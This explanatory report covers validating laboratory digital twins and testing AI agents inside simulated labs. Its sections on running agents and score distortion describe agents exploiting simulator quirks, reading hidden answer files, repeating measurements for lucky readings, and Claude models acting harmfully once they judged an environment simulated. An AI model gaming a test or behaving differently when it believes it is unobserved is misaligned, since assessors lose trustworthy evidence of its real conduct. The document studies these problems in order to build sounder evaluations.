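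In a self-driving laboratory, a growing prediction error can mean that the laboratory has changed or that the agent has moved into conditions where the model was always poor. Regularly repeating one reference experiment distinguishes between these causes. If the reference result is stable while the other errors grow, the laboratory has probably not changed, and the twin needs a better model of the new conditions.

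Mertens and Denil continuously check a model of a port crane using only data from normal operation, and re-estimate its parameters when the errors indicate a change. They also review a system for a small production line that has separate thresholds for a warning and a failure. Operating data are easy to collect, but they cover only the conditions in which the equipment happens to run, and nobody controls when an operation repeats. A laboratory can overcome both limits by reserving a few wells on each plate for test experiments.

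### Recalibration and revalidation

When an alarm proves real, the team should check the likely causes separately before adjusting the model, for example by weighing a dispense or reading a second thermometer. A lower yield could come from a weaker reagent, a slower pump or a cooler heater, and changing the rate constant could make the model fit the data in any of these cases. The team should therefore adjust only the parameter that has changed.

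Software for choosing experiments, such as that of Laky and colleagues, can then find the runs that best determine this parameter, but it should count only the earlier experiments that provide information about it. After a pump is replaced, for example, earlier data can still be used to estimate the activation energy but can't be used to estimate the new pump's flow rate. If the software uses them for the flow rate anyway, it will underestimate the uncertainty and recommend too few runs.

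The number of new measurements needed depends on what has changed. Zhang tested this by treating parts of six public datasets as new laboratories and updating the model with up to 20 measurements from each. The updates brought the error to within 1.25 times its level during development in 94% of cases with new chemistry, 90% with a new laboratory and only 40% with a new device. Under a stricter rule that gives no credit for errors smaller than the measurement noise, the figure for new chemistry falls to 27%, so the 94% should not be taken as typical. The low figure for new devices suggests that a change in hardware more often requires a new model instead of new parameters.

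A change may invalidate only part of the validation. The table applies when the modeller measured each part of the twin separately, instead of combining, for example, the dye's strength and the pipette's error into one parameter.

| Change | Earlier tests that no longer apply | Earlier tests that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New pump or pipette | Volumes, flow times, reservoir forecasts | Layout; reaction rates at known concentrations |
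| New reagent lot | Concentrations, colours, yields | Volumes of similar liquids; collisions |
| New deck layout | Collisions, reach, travel times, camera readings by position | Reaction rates; pipette accuracy |
| New camera or plate reader | Predicted readings and their noise | Volumes; the reactions themselves |
| Software update | Anything the updated part calculates | Parts that do not depend on it |

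The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also lists changes that are easier to overlook, such as new data sources and new questions for the twin to answer. If a team has tested a twin for forecasting reservoir levels and starts using it to choose temperatures, the earlier tests do not cover the new use, even though the equipment is the same.

For a routine replacement, such as a new reagent lot, a short comparison may be enough. A team could run a reference experiment four times before the change and four times after. With a repeatability of 3 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the comparison would probably reveal a shift of 6 points but would often miss one of 3. A software update takes less work to check, because the team can replay old experiments through the new version and see which predictions change.

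### A twin that learns from shared data

Some twins change with every experiment. *A collaborative digital twin built on FAIR data and compute infrastructure* (Deucher, Verduzco and colleagues, 2025) describes one for mixing food dyes with equipment that costs less than 10 US dollars. Contributors add up to 20 drops each of red, yellow, blue and green dye to water, dilute the mixture and photograph it on a printed template. Software extracts the average colour and adds it to an online database. When someone requests a target colour, the twin trains a Gaussian process on all the data so far, predicts the colour of every possible recipe and recommends the closest match.

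The team started with seven recipes and compared a single researcher looking for one colour with four researchers looking for different colours and sharing their results. One person played all four. By the fifth recipe for each colour, the shared model had at least 23 earlier results to learn from and the solo model had 11, but only the search for a dark red clearly benefited. The searches for red and orange had covered some of the same recipes, whereas results for blue were little help with yellow. The amount of data in a shared twin is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular experiment.

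Deucher and colleagues report how far each mixture was from the target colour, measured as a distance between red, green and blue values on a scale of 0 to 255. This distance is useful for judging the search, but it does not measure how accurately the twin predicts colours. Three of the four targets were well outside the range that the dyes could produce, so no mixture could have matched them, even with a perfect twin. In photographs, the fifth red mixture was about 88 units from its target. The twin may have predicted that colour correctly and recommended the recipe because no possible mixture was closer.

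The team could have run a held-out test with almost no extra work. The model already predicted each mixture's colour from earlier data before the mixture was made, so they only had to save the prediction and compare it with the photograph. An error of about 30 units would be the best anyone could expect, because samples varied by that much. Five photographs of the same red mixture varied by only about 7 units, so most of the variation probably came from preparing the mixtures. The team would also need to test some random recipes, because recommended ones cluster around the targets.

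An earlier test of the twin does not automatically apply after retraining. The team could keep a fixed set of recipes out of training and test every new version on them. If a contributor uploaded photographs with the wrong white balance, the errors on this set would rise, and the software could return to the previous version. Such problems are likely when contributors use different cameras and lighting, but the demonstration could not reveal them because one person did all the work. To find out how well the twin works for a newcomer, the team would have to train it without any of one contributor's results and then predict that contributor's colours.

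## Running AI agents inside a twin

To test an AI agent in a twin, an assessor gives the agent a task and lets it issue laboratory actions, and the twin returns simulated results. The rules of the test matter as much as the twin's accuracy. Even a well-validated twin gives a misleading score if the agent can see information that no real instrument would show, or if the simulation never includes failures.

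### Setting up the test

A test based on Qin and colleagues' dye-mixing laboratory might look like this:

| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The target absorbances, each plate-reader result, and the wells and tips that remain |
| What it can do | Choose four volumes, mix them, read a well, weigh the plate, or stop |
| What stays hidden | The true strength of each dye, the pipette's error and the schedule of faults |
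| Budget | 48 wells, 96 tips and four hours of simulated time |
| Fault | From round 12, one tip position delivers 20% too little |
| Score | The true error of the one recipe that the agent submits at the end |

*Words to World* (2026) includes a simulated biology laboratory with the same parts. The agent receives the scientific goal, the permitted operations, recent results and the remaining budget. It isn't told what each well contains, so it has to request camera views and interpret them. The fault schedule and the exact conditions for success are also hidden from it. If an operation has an uncertain or partial effect, the agent is supposed to look again before it retries.

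Hidden values need protection if the agent can write and run code, as Qin and colleagues' agent could. An agent that shares a computer with the simulator might open the file that contains the dye strengths. It is safer to run the simulator on a separate machine that accepts only laboratory commands.

A simulated laboratory is better than a physical one for scoring agents, because the assessor knows the true answer. The assessor can ask the agent for a single final recipe and calculate its absorbance without noise. The agent then gains nothing by repeating a mixture in the hope of a lucky reading, as Opus 5 did late in its dye campaigns.

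A run can also be scientifically invalid even when the instruments work correctly, for example if every transfer is accurate but the agent forgets a control. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that instrument success and scientific validity need different evaluators. It also cites a 2025 study in which answering questions about a field well did not reliably translate into laboratory competence, so a written exam is a poor substitute for either evaluator.

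### Introducing faults

The simplest way to introduce faults is to reject some of the agent's commands at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) does this to 10% or 30% of tool calls, to imitate network timeouts and similar errors. An agent can overcome such faults by retrying. Even at 30%, the chance that four attempts in a row fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A clogged pipette tip is harder to handle because the robot reports success, and repeating the transfer with the same tip gives the same error.

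*AgentCheck* (2026) alters the replies that tools send to an agent to compare faults in a tool's execution with faults in the quality of the data. Five agent set-ups passed about 92% of the tests with execution faults, but only about 48% of those with data faults. The set-ups used models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, so current agents would probably do better on both. Still, a test with only obvious failures is likely to overstate how well an agent copes with a real laboratory, where many faults produce plausible numbers.

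A fault test is fair only if the agent has a chance to notice the fault. *SSCBench* (2026), which uses simulated shops and airlines, selects cases in which the agent can see evidence of the fault before relying on the false information. It runs the faulty version of a task only if the agent has already solved the normal version, since otherwise a failure might have nothing to do with the fault. In the dye test, the agent can find the weak tip position by weighing the plate, so its permitted actions must include weighing or some other check of the volume.

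Some runs should contain no fault, because the assessor needs to measure both the share of faults the agent detects and the share of normal runs in which it raises a false alarm. An agent that stopped every campaign to report a clogged tip would detect every real clog but would be unusable.

### Worlds with invented laws

Some test environments calculate results from laws their programmers invented, some reuse data from past experiments, and some simulate a robot's movements in a room. Environments with invented laws are useful for testing whether an agent can learn from experiments, because the agent cannot look up the answer.

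*ChemGymRL* (Beeler, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) is an early virtual chemistry laboratory for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error over many attempts. It has separate benches for reaction, extraction and distillation, and vessels can move between them. At the reaction bench, the agent can add reactants and change the temperature and volume. It observes the temperature, volume, pressure, remaining reactants and a spectrum of the light that the mixture absorbs, but not the list of substances in the vessel. At the extraction bench, it observes the layers of liquid but not what is dissolved in them. The team kept the chemistry much simpler than in reality so that attempts would run quickly.

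Qiu, Li and Wang (2026), in *ChemWorld*, treat the laws themselves as something to vary. Their software, released in August 2026, builds simulated laboratories from nine kinds of component, including reaction, crystallisation, distillation, continuous flow and measurement. Each world has two parts, written as

W = (W_pub, θ).

The agent receives W_pub, the public part, which includes the components and how they connect. It also receives a task description that lists the permitted actions, instruments, budget and scoring rule. Only the assessor can see θ, which contains the hidden laws, material properties and starting conditions.

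The software first checks that each requested action is valid and within the budget, then that the current state allows it. For example, an agent cannot separate two layers of liquid before they have formed. If the action passes, the software calculates the new state provisionally, checks the result and only then makes it permanent. A failed action may use up time or materials under the rules, but it changes nothing else. It uses none of the random numbers that determine the noise in later measurements, so an early mistake doesn't change that noise.

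The most useful feature for testing agents is the fork, a copy of a world with one hidden law changed. In one fork, Qiu and colleagues changed how strongly a product moves from one liquid into another by replacing a response K with K^1.75. Suppose K is the ratio of a dye's concentration in oil to its concentration in water, and K = 4. With equal volumes of oil and water, one extraction moves 4/5, or 80%, of the dye into the oil. In the fork, the ratio is 4^1.75 ≈ 11.3, and one extraction moves 92%. If the task is to recover at least 90%, an agent needs two extractions in the original world but only one in the fork. An agent that follows a memorised recipe would do the same in both, whereas one that measures the result could save solvent in the fork.

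Because the task, actions and random numbers stay the same, any difference between the two worlds comes from the changed law. Such a clean comparison is not possible in a physical laboratory. The team made six pairs of worlds, using two changes with three random seeds each. In every pair, the same sequence of actions gave results that differed in the expected direction. The sequences were fixed in advance, so these results do not yet show whether any agent adapts to a changed law.

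ChemWorld can also replay a run exactly. It rebuilds the world from the record, resubmits every action (including failed ones) and checks that all the results match. This lets an assessor see what happened at each step, but it does not rerun the agent, which might choose differently a second time.

The team's qualification tests mostly check that the software follows its own rules:

- All 64 reference combinations of task and scenario ran to completion, and so did 52 newly generated worlds.
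- All 192 invalid actions produced the expected rejection and left the physical state unchanged.
- The software refused to build any of seven deliberately inconsistent worlds.
- All 32 tests of individual components passed, including tests that material does not appear or disappear.

This verifies the software thoroughly but does not validate it, because the expected results came from the team's own models and no one compared them with a real reaction. Qiu and colleagues state that their virtual instruments are software models "rather than digital twins calibrated to particular devices". They also had one AI agent run one experiment, which included a reaction and a distillation. The agent finished in 15 actions without an error, using all four permitted measurements, 85% of the sample and 78% of the available time. This confirmed that an agent can operate the software through its public interface,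 but the team does not present it as a measure of skill.

For future comparisons, ChemWorld records 19 measures of how an agent works, such as how it gathers evidence and uses its budget, without combining them into one score. This is sensible, because a combined score would require someone to decide how many wasted samples are as bad as one missing control. A good result would be evidence that an agent can plan experiments, learn an unfamiliar rule and recover from mistakes, but not that it knows real chemistry or that its protocol would work on a real robot.

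Researchers can also use invented laws to test whether an agent notices that its own model is wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. The simulator was sometimes too coarse or left out part of the physics. The agents reported each property with a range they were 95% sure contained the true value.

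When the simulator lacked some physics, most of the nine models gave ranges that contained the true value in 20% to 62% of cases, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra named the missing physics in 66% of episodes, but it often chose experiments in which the simulator's error hardly mattered, such as gentle heating. This skill is valuable for an agent that will plan its work with a digital twin. Weston and colleagues could measure it because they knew the exact answer, which an assessor in a physical laboratory rarely does.

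### Environments made from past data

A second approach uses measurements from real experiments. In *Olympus*, Häse, Aldeghi and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets from chemistry and materials science, two of them on mixing colours, and trained a neural network on each to predict the result of an experiment at any settings, including realistic scatter. Such a surrogate model takes about a millisecond per prediction, so researchers can compare many optimisation methods over thousands of simulated experiments.

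The team considered a surrogate accurate if its rank correlation with the measured results was above 0.90, both on the training data and on a random fifth of the data kept for testing. That is a reasonable standard for telling good conditions from bad ones, but, as with the ten predicted yields, a surrogate can meet it and still rank the best conditions poorly. Some of the tasks are also easy. Choosing settings at random came close to the best result within a few trials on six of the ten surrogates, including both colour datasets, so a planner that does well on those six may not be much better than chance.

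*Summit* (2020) is a similar collection for chemical reactions, on which Bayesian optimisation performed very well. One of its tests calculates results from published rate laws for a reaction in a tube, and others use surrogates trained on published data (Summit, *Already Implemented Benchmarks*). Both collections were designed for software that proposes numerical settings, but a language-model agent in a real laboratory also decides which sample to measure, whether to trust the reading and when to stop.

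Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested these decisions by replaying real measurements. They had prepared a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidants at four doses each and four controls, to find good conditions for making an orange azo compound. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then analysed the wells by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates a mixture and identifies its parts by mass. The researcher asked the agent to measure every well, so this campaign could not show how well it chose which wells to measure.

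The team therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator. Whenever the agent selected a well, the simulator returned the file that the real instrument had recorded for that well. The agent, its analysis tools and the checks on its requests stayed the same. The team ran 23 campaigns on the simulator, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections, where each injection measures one sample.

| Budget | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
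|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 injections | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 injections | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 or more injections | 14 of 14 | 29% with 8 |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. Liu and colleagues describe random selection as a simple reference rather than a fair competitor, because other methods could also use the plate's layout. For example, a fixed rule could measure all six oxidants at the same dose, then try the other doses of the best one. Judging by the team's absorbance results, this rule would reach the best well by the ninth injection, whichever dose it started with, as long as no injection needed repeating. The agent's result is good, but it does not show that the agent chooses better than a simple rule.

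The score also measured something other than the assigned task. The agent was told to find the best dose of each oxidant and rank all six, but the headline result is how soon it found the single best well. An agent that followed the instructions had good reason to measure wells that were unlikely to be the best. The budget also affected its behaviour. In the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent went through the wells in order and reached the best one only on its 21st injection. An assessor who tested only that budget would have concluded that the agent searches worse than chance.

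### Why replay cannot answer for new experiments

A replay can return only results that someone has already recorded. In Liu and colleagues' plate, the best oxidant was potassium permanganate. At four doses, each double the one before, it gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% as much product as in its best well. The team made each mixture only once, so the drop at the third dose could be a real effect or a mistake in preparing the well. A careful chemist would prepare that mixture again or try a dose between the third and the fourth. The archive has no file for either experiment, and an agent that requests the same well again will get the same file.

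A surrogate model would estimate the result for the untested dose. The results at three successive doses were 78%, 27% and 100% of the best result, so a straight line between the last two gives 64% at their midpoint. Because the results vary so much from dose to dose, the real value could be far from 64%. If the assessor scores the agent against that estimate, the test partly measures whether the agent agrees with the surrogate.

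Most archives cover only a tiny part of what an agent might try. Red, yellow, blue and water, measured in steps of 10 microlitres, can fill a 250-microlitre well in 3,276 ways. One campaign of 48 rounds covers at most 1.5% of these, and many of its recipes lie close to the earlier software's target. Replay works best when the agent has a short list of choices and the laboratory has measured all of them, as on Liu and colleagues' plate.

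Replay also removes the variation between repeated measurements. Every campaign with 12 or more injections recovered the complete reference ranking of the six oxidants, even though three of them were too close to rank reliably from the physical measurements. The agents could match the reference because they received the same files used to produce it, including the same errors. The order of those three might well change in a new physical experiment.

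The order of measurements makes no difference in a replay either. On a real instrument, the twelfth sample waits almost three hours longer than the first and may deteriorate, and traces of one sample can carry over into the next. A replay can show whether an agent interprets real data correctly and chooses well among known options, but not whether it would design a good new experiment.

### Simulated rooms and robots

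Embodied simulators test whether software can control a robot's body. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LabUtopia*, created one for chemistry laboratories, using the same Nvidia simulator as MATTERIX. It includes more than 100 laboratory scenes and 30 tasks at five levels:

1. A single action, such as picking up a beaker or pressing a button.
2. Two or three actions in a row.
3. Short tasks with unfamiliar objects, materials or surroundings.
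4. Long procedures, such as cleaning a beaker.
5. Tasks in which the robot also drives around the laboratory.

The team tested two systems that learn by imitating demonstrations, ACT and Diffusion Policy, using 150 recorded episodes and 60 test episodes for each task. On single actions, ACT succeeded in 72% to 97% of tests and Diffusion Policy in 65% to 100%. On the second level, ACT succeeded in 55% to 87%, but Diffusion Policy fell to between 10% and 68%, often because it stopped moving before the end of the task.

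Both systems' performance depended heavily on whether they had seen an object's shape in training. After training on objects of very different sizes, ACT picked up familiar ones in 31% of tests and unfamiliar ones in 2%. Long procedures were harder still. In the beaker-cleaning task, ACT's success rate fell from 99% at the first of seven steps to 1.6% at the last. If 1.6% is the share of runs that completed all seven steps, ACT succeeded at each step about 55% of the time on average. Even a 90% success rate per step would give only 48% over the whole procedure.

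These scores measure vision and movement. They are weak evidence of scientific judgement, because the systems copied demonstrations and did not choose experiments. They are also weak evidence about today's language-model agents, which usually send commands to separate motion software instead of controlling each joint. LabUtopia's chemistry is a particular weakness because it relies on a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to predict what happens when any of the 200 substances in its database are mixed. The prediction determines the product and colour in the simulation, even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues name the lack of comparison with a physical laboratory as a main limitation.

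*QuOptLab* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a simulated robot with an agent that makes scientific decisions. The agent, which uses GPT-6 Astra, receives camera images of a virtual optics laboratory, moves components with a robot arm and measures the thickness of thin films. It could improve its method on five films of known thickness, and the team scored it on 20 others. In the best run under normal conditions, the typical error fell from 2.7 to 0.26 nanometres over six rounds.

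Part of that improvement came from correcting for irregularities in the surface under the film, a source of error that the programmers had included in the twin. This is evidence that the agent diagnosed the error well, and the separate test films make it unlikely that it simply fitted its method to the known ones. Whether the same method would work on a real bench depends on errors that the programmers may not have thought of.

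### What distorts the scores

An agent that searches for a high score can find simulator errors that raise its score, even if it does not recognise them as errors. Suppose a twin rounds every change in a dye reservoir's volume to the nearest microlitre. An agent that draws 0.4 microlitres 100 times would collect 40 microlitres of dye without lowering the recorded volume. A real reservoir would lose the 40 microlitres, and few pipettes could dispense such a small volume as 0.4 microlitres accurately.

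Some defences are simple. The software can check that the total amount of each substance stays constant, which would reveal the free dye. LabUtopia counts a task as successful only if the goal state lasts for two seconds after the robot's final action, so a door that only swings through the right position does not count as open. An assessor can also rerun the best protocols with slightly different parameters, or in a second simulator built by other people. If a gain disappears, it probably came from a quirk of the first model.

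A twin that omits faults and gives unrealistically clean readings favours careless agents. In a twin without noise, an agent that measures every mixture twice explores half as many mixtures as one that never repeats and will probably score lower, even though repeating measurements might help it in a noisy laboratory. Summit's flow-reaction test adds no noise unless the user asks for it, and Olympus adds noise to the results but not, by default, to the amounts dispensed. *LabOSBench* (2026), which tests agents on web-based imitations of scientific instruments, lists delays, calibration uncertainty and real failure modes among the things it cannot fully reproduce.

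A simulator that replays real data can still leave out failures that were fixed by a retry. In Liu and colleagues' replay, the simulator used the latest valid file for each well and returned a failed one only if no valid file existed. A sample that failed at first and worked on a second attempt would therefore appear to have worked immediately, while the two wells that never gave usable data would fail every time. The agent was instructed to retry failed wells once, but retrying an injection could never help in the replay.

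Simulators also tend to give more helpful error messages than real equipment does. QuOptLab gives the agent a reason whenever it rejects a movement, and PRISM and VERID also return messages that an agent can act on. This is realistic if the physical laboratory has the same software. During Liu and colleagues' physical campaign, the control software refused or postponed 12 requests and gave a reason each time. But the agent received no message when a sample failed to transfer properly, and had to work that out from the data. *APEXA* (2026), which covers agents at a synchrotron (a powerful X-ray source), describes a harder case in which the gateway to the equipment can drop a command without reporting it. An agent that relies on clear messages might then report a result from a measurement that never took place. An assessor can measure this reliance by running the same test with detailed messages,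 with bare error codes and with some commands that silently have no effect.

An agent that already knows the published results can look better at experimenting than it is. The data behind Olympus and Summit have been public for years, so a language model may have learned the best conditions during training. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) notes that differences in what agents already know make them harder to compare. Prior knowledge is welcome in a test of whether an agent can improve a yield, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agent can learn from data.

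One way to check whether an agent already knows the answer is to ask for its best guess before it runs any experiments. Another is to change the simulated world so that remembered facts no longer apply. One of ChemWorld's forks keeps the names of the materials but swaps their hidden properties, so an agent that relies on the names will choose badly. In Liu and colleagues' replay, none of the six campaigns with one or two injections identified the best well. This is only weak evidence that the agent did not know the answer in advance, because it only named wells it had measured, so a correct guess about an unmeasured well would not have been recorded.

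An agent may also act differently if it believes it is in a simulation, for example by risking a collision it would avoid on a real robot. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that their instructions described as simulated. When Anthropic put two newer models in a simulated copy of one incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

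## Testing whether an agent's result in the twin holds in the laboratory

An agent may do less well in the laboratory than in a twin, even if the twin has realistic noise, hidden faults and no quirks to exploit. To find out, an assessor has to run the agent in both and compare the outcomes.

### Why an accurate twin can misjudge an agent

Validation measures a twin's error under conditions the modeller chose, but an agent chooses its own conditions and moves towards those that give the best results in the twin. In the earlier example of ten predicted yields, an agent that settled on 95 °C would beat one that settled on 80 °C by 8 points in the twin but by only 2 in the laboratory. The twin's overall error is 5 points, but its prediction is almost exact at 80 °C and 7 points too high at 95 °C.

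A twin's errors also accumulate over long procedures. In a plate-preparation experiment in *Self-Building Labs*, the agent's protocol for the liquid handler had 236 commands. If a twin predicted the effect of each command correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every command right in only about 79% of such protocols (0.999²³⁶). A small error might not matter in a fixed protocol, but an agent chooses its next step based on what it reads, so one wrong reading can lead it to run a different experiment in the twin than it would in the laboratory.

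### The paired test

In a paired test, the same agent attempts the same task from the same starting state, once in the twin and once in the laboratory. For the dye-mixing robot, the same agent means the same model version, instructions and tools, and the same software connecting them. To match the starting states, the assessor measures the strength of each dye and the volume in each reservoir, counts the remaining tips, and enters these values in the twin.

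The assessor also defines success before either run. For example, the agent might succeed if it submits a recipe within 20 rounds and three fresh wells made from that recipe have an average absorbance within 0.05 of the target at all three wavelengths. Someone other than the agent should make and measure those wells, preferably with a second plate reader. Otherwise an agent could pass because of a lucky reading or a fault in the instrument it used.

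Automated judges need checking too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical equipment, describes a benchmark of AI models that judge from images whether a robot's task succeeded. The best of the thirteen models had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. If a judge misclassified 23% of successes and 23% of failures, even a perfect twin would agree with it only 77% of the time.

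Chance also limits agreement, because a language-model agent rarely behaves the same way twice. Suppose the twin is perfect, an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, and failures are random and independent. If each run in the twin is paired with one in the laboratory, both succeed in 81% of pairs and both fail in 1%, so the results agree in only 82% of pairs.

An assessor can remove this source of disagreement by recording the agent's commands in the twin and having the robot carry out the same commands. This replay tests whether the twin predicted their outcome, but it leaves out the agent's reactions to real readings, so the assessor also needs live runs. For the live runs, it helps to run the agent perhaps 20 times in the twin from each starting state and compare the share of twin runs that succeed with the physical outcome.

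### Agreement and false clearance risk

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures for paired tests. If T is the verdict in the twin and L is the verdict in the laboratory, then

agreement = P(T = L)

false clearance risk = P(L = fail | T = pass).

The first is the share of all pairs in which the verdicts match. The second is the share of the twin's passes that fail in the laboratory. The table compares two hypothetical twins on 100 paired runs, 90 of which succeed in the laboratory.

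| | Twin that passes every run | Twin that rejects some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the twin, succeeds in the laboratory | 90 | 80 |
| Passes in the twin, fails in the laboratory | 10 | 2 |
| Fails in the twin, succeeds in the laboratory | 0 | 10 |
| Fails in the twin, fails in the laboratory | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement | 90% | 88% |
| False clearance risk | 10% | 2.4% |
| Physical failures that the twin predicts | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

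The twin that passes every run has the higher agreement, but its pass adds no information, because its false clearance risk equals the 10% failure rate of all the physical runs. The other twin reduces that risk to 2.4% but rejects ten runs that would have succeeded. Agreement is therefore a poor main measure of a twin when most runs succeed.

False clearance risk also depends on the agent. Suppose the more selective twin is used to test a weaker agent that fails 40% of its physical runs. If the twin still misses a fifth of the failures and passes eight-ninths of the successes, 13% of its passes will be false clearances. A figure measured with the strong agent would therefore badly understate the risk with the weak one.

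To calculate how often the twin and the laboratory agree, the assessor must also carry out some of the runs that the twin rejected. The assessor should report how often the twin neither accepted nor rejected a run, because a twin that classifies only the easiest tenth of runs could match the laboratory every time.

### SimVerity: lights that were still on

Zhan and colleagues studied smart homes, not laboratories, but theirs is a rare attempt to measure how often software that passes a test in a simulator also passes in a physical setting. The software switched a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay. The team ran matching trials in SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and in a real home with a camera pointed at the light. In each session, they first confirmed that the camera could distinguish on from off, requiring a brightness difference at least 20 times the usual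 scatter. They discarded sessions in which daylight or dusk made this impossible.

In the main set of 240 light trials, the simulator passed every one. How many failed in the home depended on the definition of success:

| Definition of success | Failures in the home | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system reports the command as complete when the software checks | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| The software reports the right state when it checks | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
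| The camera sees the right state at that moment | 42 of 240 | 17.5% |
| The light ends up in the right state | 0 of 240 | 0% |

All 42 failures on camera happened when the software switched a light off and checked it within a quarter of a second, before the light had gone out. The simulator predicted the final state correctly but not the timing. The same problem occurs over longer periods in laboratories. For example, an agent might tell a heating block to cool, read back the new setting, and send the arm to collect a plate that is still at 60 °C.

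The team then asked whether past trials could predict which passes were false. They grouped the trials by the definition of success, by whether the light was going on or off, and by the chain of devices involved. For each group they estimated the risk of a false pass as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k of the n passes had been false. The ½ and the 1 keep the estimate for a small group from being zero, so a group with no false passes out of nine gets an estimate of 5%.

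They froze this risk profile and tested it on an arrangement where a door sensor triggered a lamp, for which they had no physical data. The passes in this test came from real home-control software connected to virtual devices, not from the simulator. The camera recorded 38 failures in 132 trials across eleven sessions. The Brier score in the next table is the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better.

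| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Every pass carries a 1% risk | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rate for the chain of devices and the delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Past response times of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |

A forecaster who knew the overall failure rate in advance but could not tell trials apart would have scored 0.157 and 0.219 in the two periods. The risk profile did better in both, so it did separate risky trials from safe ones. In all eleven sessions, it also beat the forecast based only on the chain of devices and the delay. However, a record of how fast each device usually responds beat the profile in seven of the last eight sessions, when the team controlled the lighting with curtains. In six of those eight sessions, every trial had the same outcome, so the eight sessions provide much less evidence than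 eight separate tests would. A laboratory with stable equipment might do best to start with a plain log of each device's past failures and delays.

Adding a second simulator did not help. When the team checked it against 160 stored physical trials, its results matched the first simulator's wherever both produced one. It could not assess the 40 trials with the shortest delay because it advanced time in steps of 0.1 seconds. Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials were excluded. Similarly, two laboratory simulators that assume perfect mixing would both miss errors caused by imperfect mixing.

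The rates apply only to this home. The team repeated the basic test in 120 trials in an office and 80 in a second home, and found no false clearances. In both places, the control software waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. But the cameras there could not time events shorter than a second, so the team could not repeat the test that had produced the 42 failures. Zhan and colleagues say the rates should be measured again if the tasks, timing, equipment or measuring instrument changes.

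The team also replaced the fixed commands with live agents. One agent carried out the intended actions in all 32 physical trials, and the camera recorded 12 failures, again only when lights were going off. In simulation, two other set-ups did what the scenario required in only 52% to 88% of runs. When the team gave one of them a different language model and a different service to run it, the share rose to 100%. A paired test cannot match runs in which the agent does something else, so changing the model can alter how much evidence the test yields.

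### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Paired runs can also correct a twin's average score. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim for robots that pick up objects. It estimates the real success rate as

average simulated score over all runs + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

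Suppose an agent succeeds in 92% of 1,000 runs in a dye-mixing twin, and the assessor picks 60 of those runs at random and repeats them in the laboratory. If 55 of the 60 succeeded in the twin and 51 succeeded in the laboratory, the correction is (51 − 55)/60, or −6.7 percentage points, and the estimated laboratory success rate is 85.3%. The correction removes the twin's bias on average, however large that bias is, provided that the repeated runs are a random sample of the same tasks. If the assessor instead picks the tasks that are easiest for the robot, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

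The team tested a robot arm on toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs of real and simulated runs for each control system. For the first system, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding up to 700 extra simulated runs narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a width of 0.187 to 0.160. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone would have needed for the same precision. For a second system, with over 2,100 extra simulated runs, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed over 20% fewer real trials.

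The method gave no benefit when the team restricted the second system to three easy starting positions. The robot did well with most objects from those positions, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences, so the correlation was about −0.05. Tests of laboratory agents could easily have the same problem. If nearly every agent completes nearly every task, the few failures may be mostly bad luck, which no twin can predict.

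The best possible saving follows from a short calculation. Let σ² be the variance of the laboratory scores, n the number of pairs and ρ the correlation between the twin's scores and the laboratory's. If simulated runs are unlimited and the twin's scores receive the ideal weight, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²).

Without the twin it would be σ²/n, so 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance that remains.

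| Correlation | Variance that remains | Pairs that match 100 physical runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 |
| 0.54 | 71% | 71 |
| 0.72 | 48% | 48 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |

The more selective of the two imaginary twins above has a correlation of 0.54. It predicts eight of ten failures but would save only 29% of the physical runs.

Actual savings are usually smaller than the table suggests. SureSim gives the simulated scores full weight instead of the ideal weight. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the share of variance that remains is 2(1 − ρ), which is 56% for a correlation ρ of 0.72. When the correlation is below 0.5, the share exceeds 100% and adding the twin makes the estimate less precise. SureSim's intervals are also wider because their guarantee holds for small samples.

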